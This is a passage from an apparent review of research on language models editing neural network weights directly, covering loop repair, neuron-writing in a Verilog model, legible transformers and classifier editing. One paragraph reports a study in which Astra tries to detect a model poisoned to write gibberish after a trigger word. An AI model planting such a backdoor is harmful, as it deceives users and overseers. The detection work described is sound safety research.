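| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.17% | (+0.90) | 82.89% | (−0.74) |
| IFEval (instructions) | 21.40% | +36.72 | 89.30% | +1.85 |
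| SciBench (college science) | 1.38% | +17.11 | 72.46% | +3.03 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.00% | 0.00 | 1.54% | +1.54 |

The table lists eight edits that Astra kept. Seven raised accuracy and one had no effect. The large gains are all in the small model, on tests where it scored very low before editing. In the 9-billion-parameter model, neither the gain on SciCode (one more problem solved out of 65) nor the gain on IFEval (about five more prompts out of 271) is convincing on its own.

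Astra's decisions to discard edits look sensible. Using only practice questions, it kept eight edits that raised accuracy by 11.8 points on average and discarded six that would have changed it by −0.01 points on average. The option to discard edits is a strength of the procedure, since an editor that always submitted the best-looking candidate would have submitted three more edits that lowered accuracy.

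Practice scores greatly overstated the gains from editing. In all 14 searches, the best practice gain was larger than the gain on the final test. The largest gap for the 9-billion-parameter model was in mathematics, where one edit raised the practice score by 29.69 points but lowered the test score by 0.35. One cause is selection bias, since these are the best practice results from many attempts. The questions also differed. The unedited model scored 54.69% in practice and 97.70% in the test, so the practice questions were much harder or the model had less room to answer them. In SciCode practice, the model was given correct code for the earlier steps of each problem, whereas in the test it had to build on its own code. The small model's practice score rose from 11.11% to 50.00%, but it still solved none of the complete problems.

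Ending loops doesn't always improve accuracy. In the medical search, one candidate edit reduced unfinished answers from 502 to 296 out of 3,072, but correct answers fell from 1,376 to 1,356. Either the newly finished answers were mostly wrong, or the edit made about as many right answers wrong as it made wrong answers right. The small model could often solve a math problem once it stopped repeating itself, but it may not have known the medical facts.

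Astra's edits also show that knowing which component to change is little help in choosing the change. In the larger model, Astra's candidate for graduate science set attention head 9 of layer 23 to zero, while its edit for scientific programming multiplied the same head's output by 2.5. Another edit multiplied the output vector of one neuron in layer 16 by −32 and gained 1.85 points on IFEval. An edit to a different layer, designed for SciBench, gained 2.21 points on IFEval. Astra found edits like these by trying them, and a readable label for the component would not have been enough to predict the multiplier.

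### Did Astra understand the weights?

An editor with 50 rounds of feedback can succeed by understanding what the weights do and deriving the right change, or by trying plausible changes and keeping the best. The final accuracy looks the same in both cases. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, makes this point and tests the first step, reading the weights without running the network.

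Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers per classifier. In two sessions with networks trained on CIFAR-10, Claude named the dataset with 90% and 92% confidence. It also noticed that the final layer treats outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 differently from the other six. In the dataset's usual order, those four are vehicles and the rest are animals.

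Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found the right group of four from the weights, but it named those outputs from memory, using the usual order. It therefore called output 2 a bird when it was an airplane. When Ahmed scrambled the weights so that the network no longer worked, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

Other mistakes followed the same pattern. Claude named CIFAR-10 as the training dataset for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. It said a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy was trained on animal photographs, and it labelled an output "frog" when the feature that raised that output was most active on trees. Ahmed concludes that Claude does local arithmetic accurately and draws on its knowledge of familiar datasets, but doesn't trace the computation from input to output.

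This is good evidence against trusting a model's labels for weights without checking them, but only indirect evidence about the MATH-500 edit. Ahmed tested a different language model, mostly in single runs, and did not test editing. Astra could also run Qwen and measure its activations, which can reveal that a label is wrong.

Goworek and colleagues tested Astra's reading of weights on networks that play simple video games. Astra named the game in every run, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. But the first layer of such a network is close to a map of the board. On three games that the researchers designed or trained themselves, Astra identified where things were but mostly missed how the game worked. In a Whac-A-Mole game, it found the nine holes but incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player has a separate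 action for whacking them.

Astra's reading of language models was similarly shallow. When one of two models had been poisoned throughout training to write gibberish after a trigger word, Astra picked it out in all 10 runs. When the poisoning came at the end of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, a score that guessing would match or beat 17% of the time. It never identified the trigger word or the behaviour. If an editor can tell that a network is odd but not what it does wrong, it would have to find a repair by testing.

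The meanings of neurons are more reliable when an editor designs them than when it infers them from a trained network. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, without running anything. In that network, two units track which way the ball is moving and four predict the column where it will land. Claude and Astra each translated the network back into a short program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Astra did much worse at writing a network to recognize handwritten digits, a task with no simple rules to encode. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for matching each image to the average picture of each digit and 97% for ordinary training.

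Despite these findings, Astra's diagnosis of Qwen was more than a lucky guess. Astra measured activations, formed a hypothesis about words of doubt and tested it, as human researchers do. In Hindustan Times, Fazl Barez of Oxford University suggests that Astra could do this only because it had learned from earlier experiments by people.

### Repairing loops without a language model

If the important part of the repair is a known technique, a fixed program should be able to carry it out. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, built such a program. Like Astra, it only runs the model forward and calculates new weights without gradients. For models that reason too long, it edits the output weights of one token, the marker that ends the reasoning:

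1. Let the model solve eight practice problems in mathematics, and record its final state h in three kinds of passage: early work, repetitive endings, and text after the final answer.
2. Find the direction d that best separates the repetitive states from the others, while staying at right angles to the average early state and the average state after an answer.
3. Add γd to the marker's output weights.

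The edit changes the marker's score by γ(d · h). In the average early state, d · h is zero, so the edit doesn't make stopping more likely. In a repetitive state, the product is positive and the marker becomes more likely. Yao sets γ to 1.05 times the marker's measured shortfall in repetitive passages, divided by the average d · h there. For example, if the shortfall is 4 and the average product is 2, γ is 2.1 and the score rises by 4.2 on average.

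Yao tested this on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per answer. Although the practice problems were all mathematical, the edited model solved 84.2% of the Python problems in the HumanEval test. The alternative, cutting off the reasoning and reserving 512 tokens for the answer, scored 69.6%.

The result depended on the practice problems. Yao repeated the procedure with five sets, and only three produced edits that passed the program's own checks. Those three edits averaged 75.4%, 5.8 points above the alternative, with a spread of 9.4 points. The headline gain therefore seems to come from a favourable set. Leaving out the two failures is legitimate because the checks are part of the method, but a user whose edit failed the checks would be left without one.

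Yao's experiment shows that a language model isn't needed to repair loops once someone knows that loops are the problem. Yao supplied that knowledge by deciding in advance which three kinds of passage to compare and which token to edit, whereas Astra had to work out comparable choices for itself. To test this kind of choice, Yao had both the fixed program and a 27-billion-parameter language model choose the type of repair for different faults, using the same tools. The program was right 83.3% of the time and the language model 33.3%. Astra is a much stronger model, so it might do better.

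In *Self-WSP* (2026), a small model proposes changes to its own weights and keeps one only if the changed model solves enough additional practice questions across two batches combined, without doing worse on either. This rule would sometimes keep a helpful edit even if the proposals were random, so the search can make progress with very little understanding. The model's contribution is the difference between its success rate and that of random proposals of the same size and number, judged by the same rule.

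*What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) tests weight edits on image generators and includes conventional controls with the same budget. A language model writes a program that changes the weights of Stable Diffusion so that, for example, a prompt for a cat produces a green cat. Across 24 such edits, programs that Astra wrote in one attempt did somewhat better in new scenes than a shared baseline, a result reported as exploratory. When language models rewrote their programs, the benchmark score rose but the advantage in new scenes did not persist. That score can rise when an image moves closer to the target words, even if the cat is not green. A hand-written extension of the baseline moved the results in the same direction as Astra's programs, so at least some of the improvement came from an idea that a person can write once and apply to every edit.

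### Comparison with fine-tuning

Small edits are unusually well suited to breaking a loop, because the model already has the ability it needs. Teaching a model a task from examples is a more general test, and fine-tuning is the obvious method to compare against. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, compared weight editing with fine-tuning on six tasks, with four language models as editors and three families of weaker models to edit.

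A model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples shift the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. In most runs, the editors, which had not been told about in-context learning, measured this shift and wrote it into the weights, so that the model performed the task with no examples in the prompt.

The smallest version of the edit uses neurons that are nearly inactive. The editor sets a neuron's input weights to respond to the format of the prompt, and its output vector to the measured shift. If the neuron's activation is 1 on prompts such as "hot ->" and close to 0 elsewhere, it adds the whole shift where the task applies and almost nothing to ordinary text. This would explain why perplexity usually stayed the same. It would also explain the main weakness, that accuracy dropped when the wording of the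 prompt changed, because the neuron wouldn't add the shift to prompts that don't match its format.

On the original wording, the edited models were about as accurate as models that saw the examples in the prompt and models fine-tuned on the same examples, including with LoRA, a common method that trains only small additional matrices. Matching fine-tuning is a better result than beating the unedited model, because fine-tuning shows how much accuracy the examples could have provided by other means. But the editing method uses a much larger language model and is no more accurate than these alternatives.

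When Skianis and Likas counted unfinished runs, one of the four editors fell below fine-tuning. The editors could also make up additional examples of the task, which gave them more information than the fine-tuned models had. Without these extra examples, only the strongest editor came close to fine-tuning.

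## Single neurons written into a hardware-code model

Kolpona (Farazi and colleagues, November 2026) improves language models that write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, by writing neurons into them. These neurons respond to a particular moment in an answer, such as when the model is about to output an invalid digit, whereas the new neurons in Skianis and Likas's experiments responded to the format of a whole prompt. A simulator tests each circuit with a testbench, a program that supplies inputs and checks the outputs, so every answer either passes or fails.

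The main model is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 295,000 neurons. Claude proposed every edit under the researchers' supervision, using software that ruled out gradients, optimizers and fitted parameters. For each neuron, Claude first chose a label describing what it should do, then calculated weights that should make it do that. The finished model contains 25 such neurons. Sixteen act when the model answers on its own, and nine act only when it works as an agent with tools.

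### Building the trigger

One of the model's recurring errors was putting decimal digits in binary numbers. In Verilog, 4'b1010 is a four-bit binary number, and a digit from 2 to 9 after the b is a syntax error.

Each new neuron has the gated form u · silu(g·x) · (p·x), where g is the trigger, p reads a signal, and u is the output vector. Farazi and colleagues call a choice of these three vectors a program.

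To build g, they record the model's internal states x where the habit starts, here just after a binary base, and at ordinary positions. The difference between the two averages is a direction d along which the two kinds of state tend to separate. They then choose a threshold τ that d·x rarely exceeds on ordinary text. The neuron has no bias term to hold this threshold, so they use a direction b for which b·x is close to 1 on every input:

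g = γ(d − τb), which gives g·x ≈ γ(d·x − τ)

If d·x is about 2 on ordinary text and 6 after a binary base, then with τ = 4 and γ = 5, g·x is −10 on ordinary text and 10 after the base. SiLU turns these into about −0.0005 and 10, so the neuron is almost inactive except after a binary base, where it is meant to act.

The gain γ has to be large because SiLU approaches zero only gradually on the negative side. With γ = 0.5, the same two inputs would give −0.27 and 0.73, and the neuron would push ordinary text in the wrong direction with over a third of its intended strength. The researchers discarded an early edit with this kind of fault, a shallow trigger that leaked into every position through the model's final normalization. They now count how often a trigger fires on several hundred thousand ordinary positions before running any accuracy test. They also give a bound on the leak. If g·x ≤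 −t, with t ≥ 1, the neuron's contribution is at most t·e⁻ᵗ·|p·x| times the length of u.

The procedure adds no neuron for some habits. It skips a habit if no such direction separates the habit's states from ordinary ones, including states that were not used to build the trigger.

### Calculating the output vector

The output vector u should lower the scores of the digits 2 to 9 without changing those of other likely tokens. A last-layer neuron with activation a changes the scores by approximately a·Ju. Each row of the matrix J describes how one token's score responds to a small change in the model's final state.

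Let A contain the rows for the target tokens followed by the rows for the protected tokens, which include the most likely tokens at the recorded positions. The requirement is Au = (δ, 0), meaning a change of δ per unit of activation for the targets and no change for the protected tokens. Many vectors satisfy this, and Farazi and colleagues take the shortest. Any part of u at right angles to all the rows of A would add length without affecting these scores, so the shortest u is a combination of the rows, u = Aᵀλ. Substituting this into the requirement gives AAᵀλ = (δ, 0), and therefore

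u = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(δ, 0)

In a two-dimensional example, the target token has row (3, 4) and the protected token has row (0, 1). For δ = −0.6, the formula gives u = (−0.2, 0). With an activation of 10, the target's score falls by 6 and the protected token's score stays the same. Without the protection, the shortest vector would be (−0.072, −0.096), which would also lower the other token's score by 0.96. Using u can still change the scores of tokens in neither group. For example, a token with row (1, 0) would lose 2 points.

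Blocking digits needs only a constant push, which p = b provides. The program for resets instead uses p to choose between two next tokens. A Verilog design can reset in step with the clock or at any moment, depending on the specification. The trigger opens where the model writes this choice into the code. There, p measures how the model represents the specification's reset wording, and the sign of p·x determines which token the neuron favours.

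### From a blocked digit to a correct circuit

The table shows six of the 12 programs that act on the model alone, with their results on practice tasks.

| Where the program acts | What it does | Before → after |
|---|---|---|
| after a binary base | blocks the digits 2–9 | pass rate 13.3% → 17.2% |
| in a port list that contains parameters | moves them to a parameter list | pass rate 39.5% → 45.7% |
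| after "output" in a port list | favours "reg" over "logic" | duplicate declarations 27 → 3 |
| at the choice of reset type | follows the specification's wording | wrong resets 52 → 21 of 128 |
| in a detected reasoning loop | ends the loop | answers at the token limit 39 → 9 of 512 |
| everywhere | lowers the score of "Wait" by 6 | pass rate 10.2% → 20.3% |

Three of these results are counts of how many times the habit occurred. They are good evidence that the neurons have their stated functions, since an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to remove duplicate declarations specifically. The other three are pass rates, and none of the remaining programs has a published pass rate.

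A program can work as intended and still leave the circuit wrong. If the number should be decimal 9 but the model has mistakenly written a binary base, blocking the digit 9 makes it write a valid but wrong number. Changing the base is the better correction, and a separate neuron that attempts this succeeded in 20 of 64 cases.

The gain from blocking digits, from 13.3% to 17.2%, is also uncertain. Single edits were tested on 128 to 512 tasks, and these percentages match 17 and 22 passes out of 128. If the sample was 128 tasks, even the most favorable case, five corrections and no new failures, would give p = 0.06 in a two-sided paired comparison.

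### Accepting or rejecting an edit

Farazi and colleagues keep an edit if it meets three conditions on practice tasks that they did not use to build it:

- It removes the mistake it was meant to remove.
- It creates no new class of mistake.
- More tasks change from fail to pass than from pass to fail.

A useless edit would meet the last condition up to half the time, and the researchers acknowledge that these small tests detect only large effects. They therefore retest accepted edits in groups on the full practice pool, using the exact paired test. This limits the risk of accepting a useless group, but a harmful edit could still pass as part of a helpful group.

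### Why fixing a rare habit gains little

Suppose the edited and unedited models attempt the same task with the same random seeds. If they write the same tokens, they submit the same design and get the same verdict. Only tasks with a changed output can affect accuracy, which gives what Farazi and colleagues call the rescue identity:

accuracy gain = P(output changes) × (r − s)

The rescue rate r is the share of changed outputs that go from fail to pass, and the breakage rate s is the share that go from pass to fail.

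On HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems, the edited model gained 16 problems and lost 5. If every output changed, the identity gives 1 × (9.76% − 3.05%) = 6.7 points. If only half changed, both rates double, and 0.5 × (19.5% − 6.1%) is again 6.7 points. The identity describes the gain but doesn't predict it, because r and s have to be measured.

Editing a neuron that seldom fires can change accuracy only slightly. If invalid binary digits occur in 4% of answers and the neuron is inactive on the rest, the edit can raise accuracy by at most 4 points. The actual gain will be smaller because many of those designs have other faults. If 30% of them pass once the digit is valid, accuracy rises by 1.2 points.

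If a trigger also fires in correct answers, the edit can break some of them, which reduces the gain further. Changing one token can change every token after it, so some correct designs become wrong by chance. The practice results suggest that this happens often. In one confirmation test, a group of edits gained 1.5 points on 21,648 answers, or about 325 more correct answers, with z = 4.2. If z is the usual paired statistic, the net gain divided by the square root of the number of changed verdicts, then about 6,000 verdicts changed, roughly 3,150 from fail to pass and 2,830 from pass to fail.

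### Four rounds of edits

VerilogEval v2 has 156 tasks, and the researchers sampled two answers per task. The table shows the 4B model answering alone, without tools.

| After round | Main programs added | Accuracy | Gain over the unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | – | 31.7% | – |
| 1 | loop control, binary digits | 44.6% | 12.8 points |
| 2 | reset wording, port declarations | 49.0% | 17.3 points |
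| 3 | loop ending, parameter lists | 54.2% | 22.4 points |
| 4 | other syntax rules | 55.4% | 23.7 points |

The 95% interval for the full gain is 17.6 to 30.1 points. The model did better on 63 tasks and worse on 9, so chance in the choice of tasks does not plausibly explain the gain.

The first round produced 12.8 of the 23.7 points gained, and its main effect was to end runaway reasoning. The number of answers that stopped at the token limit fell from 152 to 25 out of 312. Although 127 more answers finished, only 40 more were correct, partly because many of the newly finished answers contained syntax errors that later rounds removed.

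The share of the gain due to ending loops can't be measured exactly, because the first round also included the program for binary digits and the third added another loop program. The order also matters, since a syntax repair can't fix an answer that never finishes. Tasks that require a finite-state machine, a circuit that moves between a fixed set of states, gained least. Their failures are mostly errors of logic that don't appear at any single token.

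The second round of edits targeted a reset problem found in the first round's benchmark results, so from then on the benchmark was not a fully independent test. The practice pool gives a cleaner estimate for the last two rounds, which gained 1.3 points on 10,824 problems (p = 0.008) and 1.5 points on 21,648 answers. On VerilogEval, the same two rounds added 6.4 points. Some of the difference may be chance, since the benchmark is small, but the practice results suggest that these syntax repairs add a few points at most.

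### The neuron that is always on

The "Wait" program has the largest published effect on the pass rate of any single program. It has no semantic trigger, because its neuron is active at every position. It subtracts about 6 from the score of "Wait". Sampling at temperature 0.6 divides scores by 0.6, so the odds of "Wait" against any other token fall by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With the program, the model escaped 77 of 170 reasoning loops, up from 12.

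A user can do nearly the same thing without changing the weights, by lowering the word's score as the model generates text. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words in this way. Across three language models and three mathematics contests, answers became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +6.0 points. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that a penalty on such words left accuracy on MATH-500 almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues' models gave answers that averaged far below the token limit, so stopping sooner could help them less than it could help a model that got stuck on half of its answers. Farazi and colleagues do not report the obvious comparison for Kolpona, which is the unedited model with a penalty of 6 on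 "Wait".

Other settings also matter. Qwen, the model's developer, suggests a presence penalty, which discourages tokens that have already appeared, to reduce endless repetition. It also recommends allowing 81,920 tokens for hard programming problems. In Farazi and colleagues' results on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, raising the limit from 32,768 to 81,920 tokens increased the share solved by the unedited 27-billion-parameter model from 60.3% to 78.6%, a gain of 18.3 points.

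The 4B model's starting accuracy also depends on the test conditions. *ChipMATE* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 41.7% for the unedited model on VerilogEval v2, 10 points more than Farazi and colleagues found. The two papers used different prompts and token limits, so subtracting 41.7% from the edited model's 55.4% would not isolate the effect of the edit. But Farazi and colleagues measured their 23.7-point gain under one set of conditions, and a different prompt or token limit might have produced some of it without the edit.

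### Transfer to other tests

Farazi and colleagues ran the edited and unedited 4B models on six further tests, again without tools. None of the tasks in these tests had been used to build the edits.

| Test | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLLM v2.1 (Verilog) | 19.0% | 38.0% | +19.0 (95% interval 10.0 to 29.0) |
| CVDP (Verilog) | 9.0% | 17.3% | +8.3 (95% interval 2.6 to 14.7) |
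| ChipBench (Verilog) | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.0 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 84.8% | 91.5% | +6.7 (16 gained, 5 lost) |
| MBPP+ (Python) | 67.7% | 77.5% | +9.8 (49 gained, 12 lost) |
| LiveCodeBench (Python) | 42.0% | 43.5% | +1.5 (within noise) |

The gains on RTLLM and CVDP are the best evidence that the edits help with new hardware tasks, since neither test influenced the edits. On RTLLM, the share of answers in which the model finished its reasoning rose from 31% to 99%.

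The Python gains are more surprising, but they are weak evidence about the Verilog programs. A neuron that acts after a Verilog port declaration should be inactive in Python, so the improvement probably comes mostly from the programs that control loops. Finishing an answer also isn't always enough to solve the problem. On LiveCodeBench, the number of answers that hit the limit without producing a program fell from 69 to 34 out of 131, but the model solved only two more problems. ChipBench has only 30 tasks, so its unchanged score doesn't rule out a modest effect.

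### Keeping the agents' gains apart

Kolpona's highest scores come from a second component. Several copies of the model, working as agents, write and compile designs. A selection procedure then groups the designs by how they behave in simulation and submits one. On VerilogEval, the edited 4B model scores 55.4% alone, 62.5% as a single agent and 77.6% after selection. The researchers never ran the unedited 4B model in this system, so nobody knows how much of the 77.6% depends on the edits. The unedited model might make some of the same gains if it had better tools for catching syntax errors. On LiveCodeBench, where the edits hardly helped, the agents raised accuracy from 43.5% to 63.4%.

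The 27B model reaches 94.9% on VerilogEval, up from 73.1%, but almost none of that gain can be credited to neuron editing. The editing added a single program, which makes the agent more likely to begin its first answer by calling a tool. Farazi and colleagues added spare neurons with zero weights to the model and wrote the program into two of them, so they did not have to overwrite anything. On 200 practice tasks, the number of first answers that opened with a compiler call rose from 181 to 198, as intended, but the number of solved tasks stayed at 171, with seven gained and seven lost.

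### Missing random controls

Farazi and colleagues report no matched random control for any program. One useful control would keep a program's trigger but replace u with a random vector of the same length, to test whether the chosen tokens matter. Another would zero the overwritten neuron without writing a program, to measure the effect of losing it. Losing it could matter even if its average activation is low, because it could still be strongly active on rare inputs.

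Such controls can change the conclusion, as Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues found with Google's Gemma 4 models in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026). These models often repeat themselves when asked for long lists, such as all 88 constellations. The researchers ranked neurons by their influence on the repeated token, then tried zeroing, amplifying or reversing the highest-ranked ones. In the smallest model, reversing one neuron's output vector removed all 13 loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit. On 96 new answers, the edit fixed five loops but caused three, reducing the total only from 6 to 4 (p = 0.73). Fewer answers also came to a natural end.

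For each model, they also made five random edits of the same kind and size in the same layer. In the next larger model, zeroing three chosen neurons reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 new answers, and every random edit left more than 2. In the 26-billion-parameter model, they switched off three larger components instead of neurons, which worked no better than the random edits.

Lazaridis and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen3.5-4B, the model that Kolpona edits. Reversing 100 neurons reduced the number of repetitive answers from 181 to 104 out of 400. It stopped the repetition in 111 answers, though 54 of those still ran to the token limit, and introduced it in 34 others. The number of answers that ended naturally rose from 95 to 166, compared with 189 after the researchers trained the model on 20,000 examples designed to discourage loops.

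## Networks trained so that their neurons are easier to read or edit

Kolpona adds neurons with planned meanings to a model whose other neurons came from ordinary training. Researchers can also train a whole network so that its units are easier to describe or change, as concept layers do for the last step of an image classifier. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) applies this idea to all 12 layers of a small language model with 125 million parameters.

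### Units that combine two conditions

A conventional neuron computes one weighted sum of its input. Oskin's feed-forward units start from two:

A = σ(w₁ · x)  and  B = σ(w₂ · x)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each pair of values, A and B, feeds two units. One computes A·B, which means "A and B", and the other computes A·(1 − B), which means "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.8, the activations are 0.72 and 0.18. Each unit then adds its output vector multiplied by its activation, as any neuron does. Oskin set similar limits on the values that attention heads move between positions.

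These readings work only if A and B are usually close to 0 or 1. Oskin therefore added a training penalty of v(1 − v) for each value v, which is largest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. But this can produce dead units, because the average penalty equals

m(1 − m) − variance

where m is the average of v. A value that is 1 on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest has m = 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its penalty is zero. A value stuck at 0 has no variance and also a penalty of zero, although it carries no information. Training tends to reach the stuck state because it is easier to achieve, and the sigmoid is so flat there that the value seldom recovers. With this penalty, only 2% of the feed-forward values remained useful. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 240, compared with 153 when Oskin left the feed-forward values unpenalised.

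Oskin fixed this by adding a second penalty, max(0, 1 − variance/0.003), which applies only to values that hardly vary. It does not affect detectors that rarely fire, since a value that is 1 on just 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099, above the 0.003 cutoff. The penalty raised the share of useful feed-forward values to 25% and lowered LAMBADA perplexity to 144. Oskin then let each unit learn its own mixture of the logical operation and an ordinary neuron. In this model, 78% of the feed-forward values and 50% of the attention values were readable by his definition. The logical operation made up 81% of the average unit, so describing a unit as "A and B" is only approximate.

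A value counts as readable if it is within 0.1 of 0 or 1 more than half the time and has a variance of at least 0.003, even if nobody can say what it responds to. The two penalties train the network towards this definition, so the 78% is not independent evidence that people can understand the units. Many values are only just above the variance threshold, and the count can change by tens of points between stages of training.

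The readable model matched a conventional one on perplexity and LAMBADA and did slightly better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Oskin trained each version only once, so small differences in either direction are weak evidence that one is better.

### What a unit detects and what its output names

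Oskin notes that a unit can detect a clear property of the input even when its output vector promotes no recognisable category of words. Although 78% of the feed-forward values were readable as detectors, only 38.7% of the units he checked had a nameable output. That share rose to 65.3% when he also translated each layer's outputs into the final layer's format before looking for words. The remaining third or so may represent things that have no single word. For example, one operation spread over 21 units responds to clause and sentence boundaries.

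A readable unit may also have little influence on its own. Removing any single "A and B" unit typically left the model's loss unchanged, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65, which nearly doubles perplexity. In the first layer, about 180 units shared each operation, so switching off one clearly readable unit there would probably have no noticeable effect.

### What "184 times more local" compares

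To compare his units with those of the conventional model as places to edit, Oskin added a multiple of a word's vector to a unit's output vector, so that the unit promoted that word whenever it was active. He scaled the edits to have the same effect on the word at positions where the unit was active, then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited predictions at positions where it was inactive.

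| Layers | Factor by which the conventional model's predictions changed more where the unit was inactive |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.4 (no real advantage, according to Oskin) |
| 3–5 | 2.9 |
| 6–8 | 184 |
| 9–11 | 52 |

The paper's headline figure of 50 to 184 times therefore applies only to inactive positions in the upper half of the network. Over all positions, the divergence was 0.019 for the readable model and 0.026 for the conventional one, a factor of 1.4. Edits changed the readable model's predictions by almost as much in total, but the changes were concentrated where the edited unit was active.

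Much of this advantage comes from the activation function. The conventional model uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that returns small negative numbers, down to about −0.17, for many negative inputs. If an inactive neuron has the value −0.1, it still passes on a tenth of any change to its output vector, with the sign reversed. A unit trained to be almost exactly 0 when inactive passes on almost nothing. That is useful, but the test doesn't measure whether the unit's label is accurate. If a unit labelled "comparatives" were also active on dates, an edit would change predictions about dates, and those changes would be counted as on target.

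Within the readable model, units that switched more sharply between 0 and 1 leaked less (rank correlation −0.56 over 294 units), while units with a nameable output tended to leak more (+0.48). Oskin concludes that a unit's pattern of activity, rather than its meaning, makes it a good place to edit.

He also wrote a new condition into one unit, setting A to respond to "king" and B to "France". The unit's activation reached 0.35 when both were present and was exactly 0 otherwise. A conventional neuron can also respond only to the combination, although Oskin argues that it can't because it has only one weighted sum. For example, if the two signals are each 0 or 1, a ReLU neuron that computes max(0, king + France − 1) is active only when both are present. The advantage of Oskin's unit is that the two conditions have separate weights, which makes them easier to write. Oskin tested only whether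 the unit was active at the right times, not whether it could correct an answer.

In a further experiment, he penalised units for being active together. Changing a concept had required editing a median of 562 units in the original model, but with the penalty a single unit was enough. The divergence at inactive positions fell from 0.002–0.014 to about 0.0001, and accuracy on LAMBADA hardly changed (23.9%, compared with 23.2%). But the share of feed-forward values that were readable by his own measure fell from 79% to 62%.

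Oskin did not test whether any of these edits raised accuracy on a task. The edits show that an edit can stay local, which limits side effects, but a local edit can still make the answers worse.

### Rehearsing edits while training image classifiers

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* measures both the success of edits and their cost in accuracy. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 5.5 made over 90% of its edits in a classifier's final layer. The researchers therefore rehearse such edits throughout training, in four steps:

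1. Pick a concept, such as a bird species, and a class to move it to.
2. Compare the network's features on four images of the concept with its features on other images, and calculate an edit to the final layer from the difference.
3. Test the edit on four more images of the concept and on images whose predictions should stay the same.
4. Adjust all the original weights so that this kind of edit would work better, then discard the edit itself.

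One version of the edit takes the eight features that respond most specifically to the concept, raises their weights to the new class, and lowers their weights to the old one by the same amount. This amount comes from the formula Oikarinen and colleagues used to correct ImageNet predictions, with the sum of the eight features replacing the score of one named concept.

GPT-6 Astra and Opus then edited standard and prepared networks in nine combinations of dataset, task and architecture. The tasks were to move a concept to another class, correct a frequent confusion between two classes, or correct misclassified sketches. The two models saw neither the images nor the name of the concept. They could only measure how the network responded to a few examples, read some of its weights and make up to eight edits. The experiment therefore shows how training affects editing, but gives little evidence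 of whether readable labels help.

The main measure is the net score, the share of target images that changed as intended minus the share of other images that the edit harmed. Preparation raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.74 for Astra and from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus. The gains were largest where standard networks were hard to edit. For confusions in Entity-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet, Astra's score rose from 0.46 to 0.79. In four of the nine combinations, preparation made little difference on average. An older method, which rehearses gradient steps instead, scored 0.71 and 0.68, and its difference from the new method could be due to chance. Three weaker language models did not benefit reliably from either method.

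With every training method, the edits lowered accuracy on the full test sets by 3 to 4 points on average. When an edit moves a concept to a new class, part of this drop is an artefact, because the moved images are still scored against their original labels. On CIFAR-100, this accounts for at most 1 point. But accuracy also fell when the edits were meant to correct errors, as in the results for Opus.

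| Errors to correct | Standard: target errors corrected | Standard: overall accuracy, in points | Prepared: target errors corrected | Prepared: overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 confusions, ResNet-18 | 61% | −0.8 | 64% | −1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 confusions, vision transformer | 62% | −0.2 | 74% | −0.2 |
| Entity-30 confusions, ResNet-50 | 45% | −1.0 | 77% | −2.4 |
| PACS sketches, ResNet-18 | 78% | −3.4 | 79% | −5.4 |
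| PACS sketches, vision transformer | 88% | −4.1 | 91% | −6.6 |

The net score can be high while accuracy falls because the target group is much smaller than the rest of the test set. Suppose a network classifies 9,070 of 10,000 test images correctly, and 40 of its errors are the kind the edit is meant to fix. The edit fixes 31 of those 40 (77%). If it also breaks 3.2% of the correct answers, as Opus's edits to the prepared Entity-30 networks did, it makes 290 of them wrong. Overall accuracy then falls by 2.6 points, although the net score is 0.74. The edit could still be worthwhile if the target errors are much more serious than the new ones.

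Preparing the networks did not reduce this loss of accuracy. Across all nine combinations, Opus's edits lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points in standard networks and 3.9 points in prepared ones. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds, Opus changed the final layer of the standard ResNet-18 about five times as much as that of the prepared one, yet the standard network lost less accuracy (5.1 points compared with 6.3).

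Preparing a network in this way can also change its accuracy before any edit. The prepared networks started 4 to 6 points higher on Waterbirds, but the prepared vision transformer started 5 points lower on PACS.

### Swapping the vectors of a word

*STEM* (Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ties some of a language model's parameters to individual tokens. In some layers, it replaces the signal p·x in each gated neuron with a number looked up for the current token. Each token thus has its own list of numbers, one per neuron, and an editor knows which token a list belongs to without interpreting any neuron.

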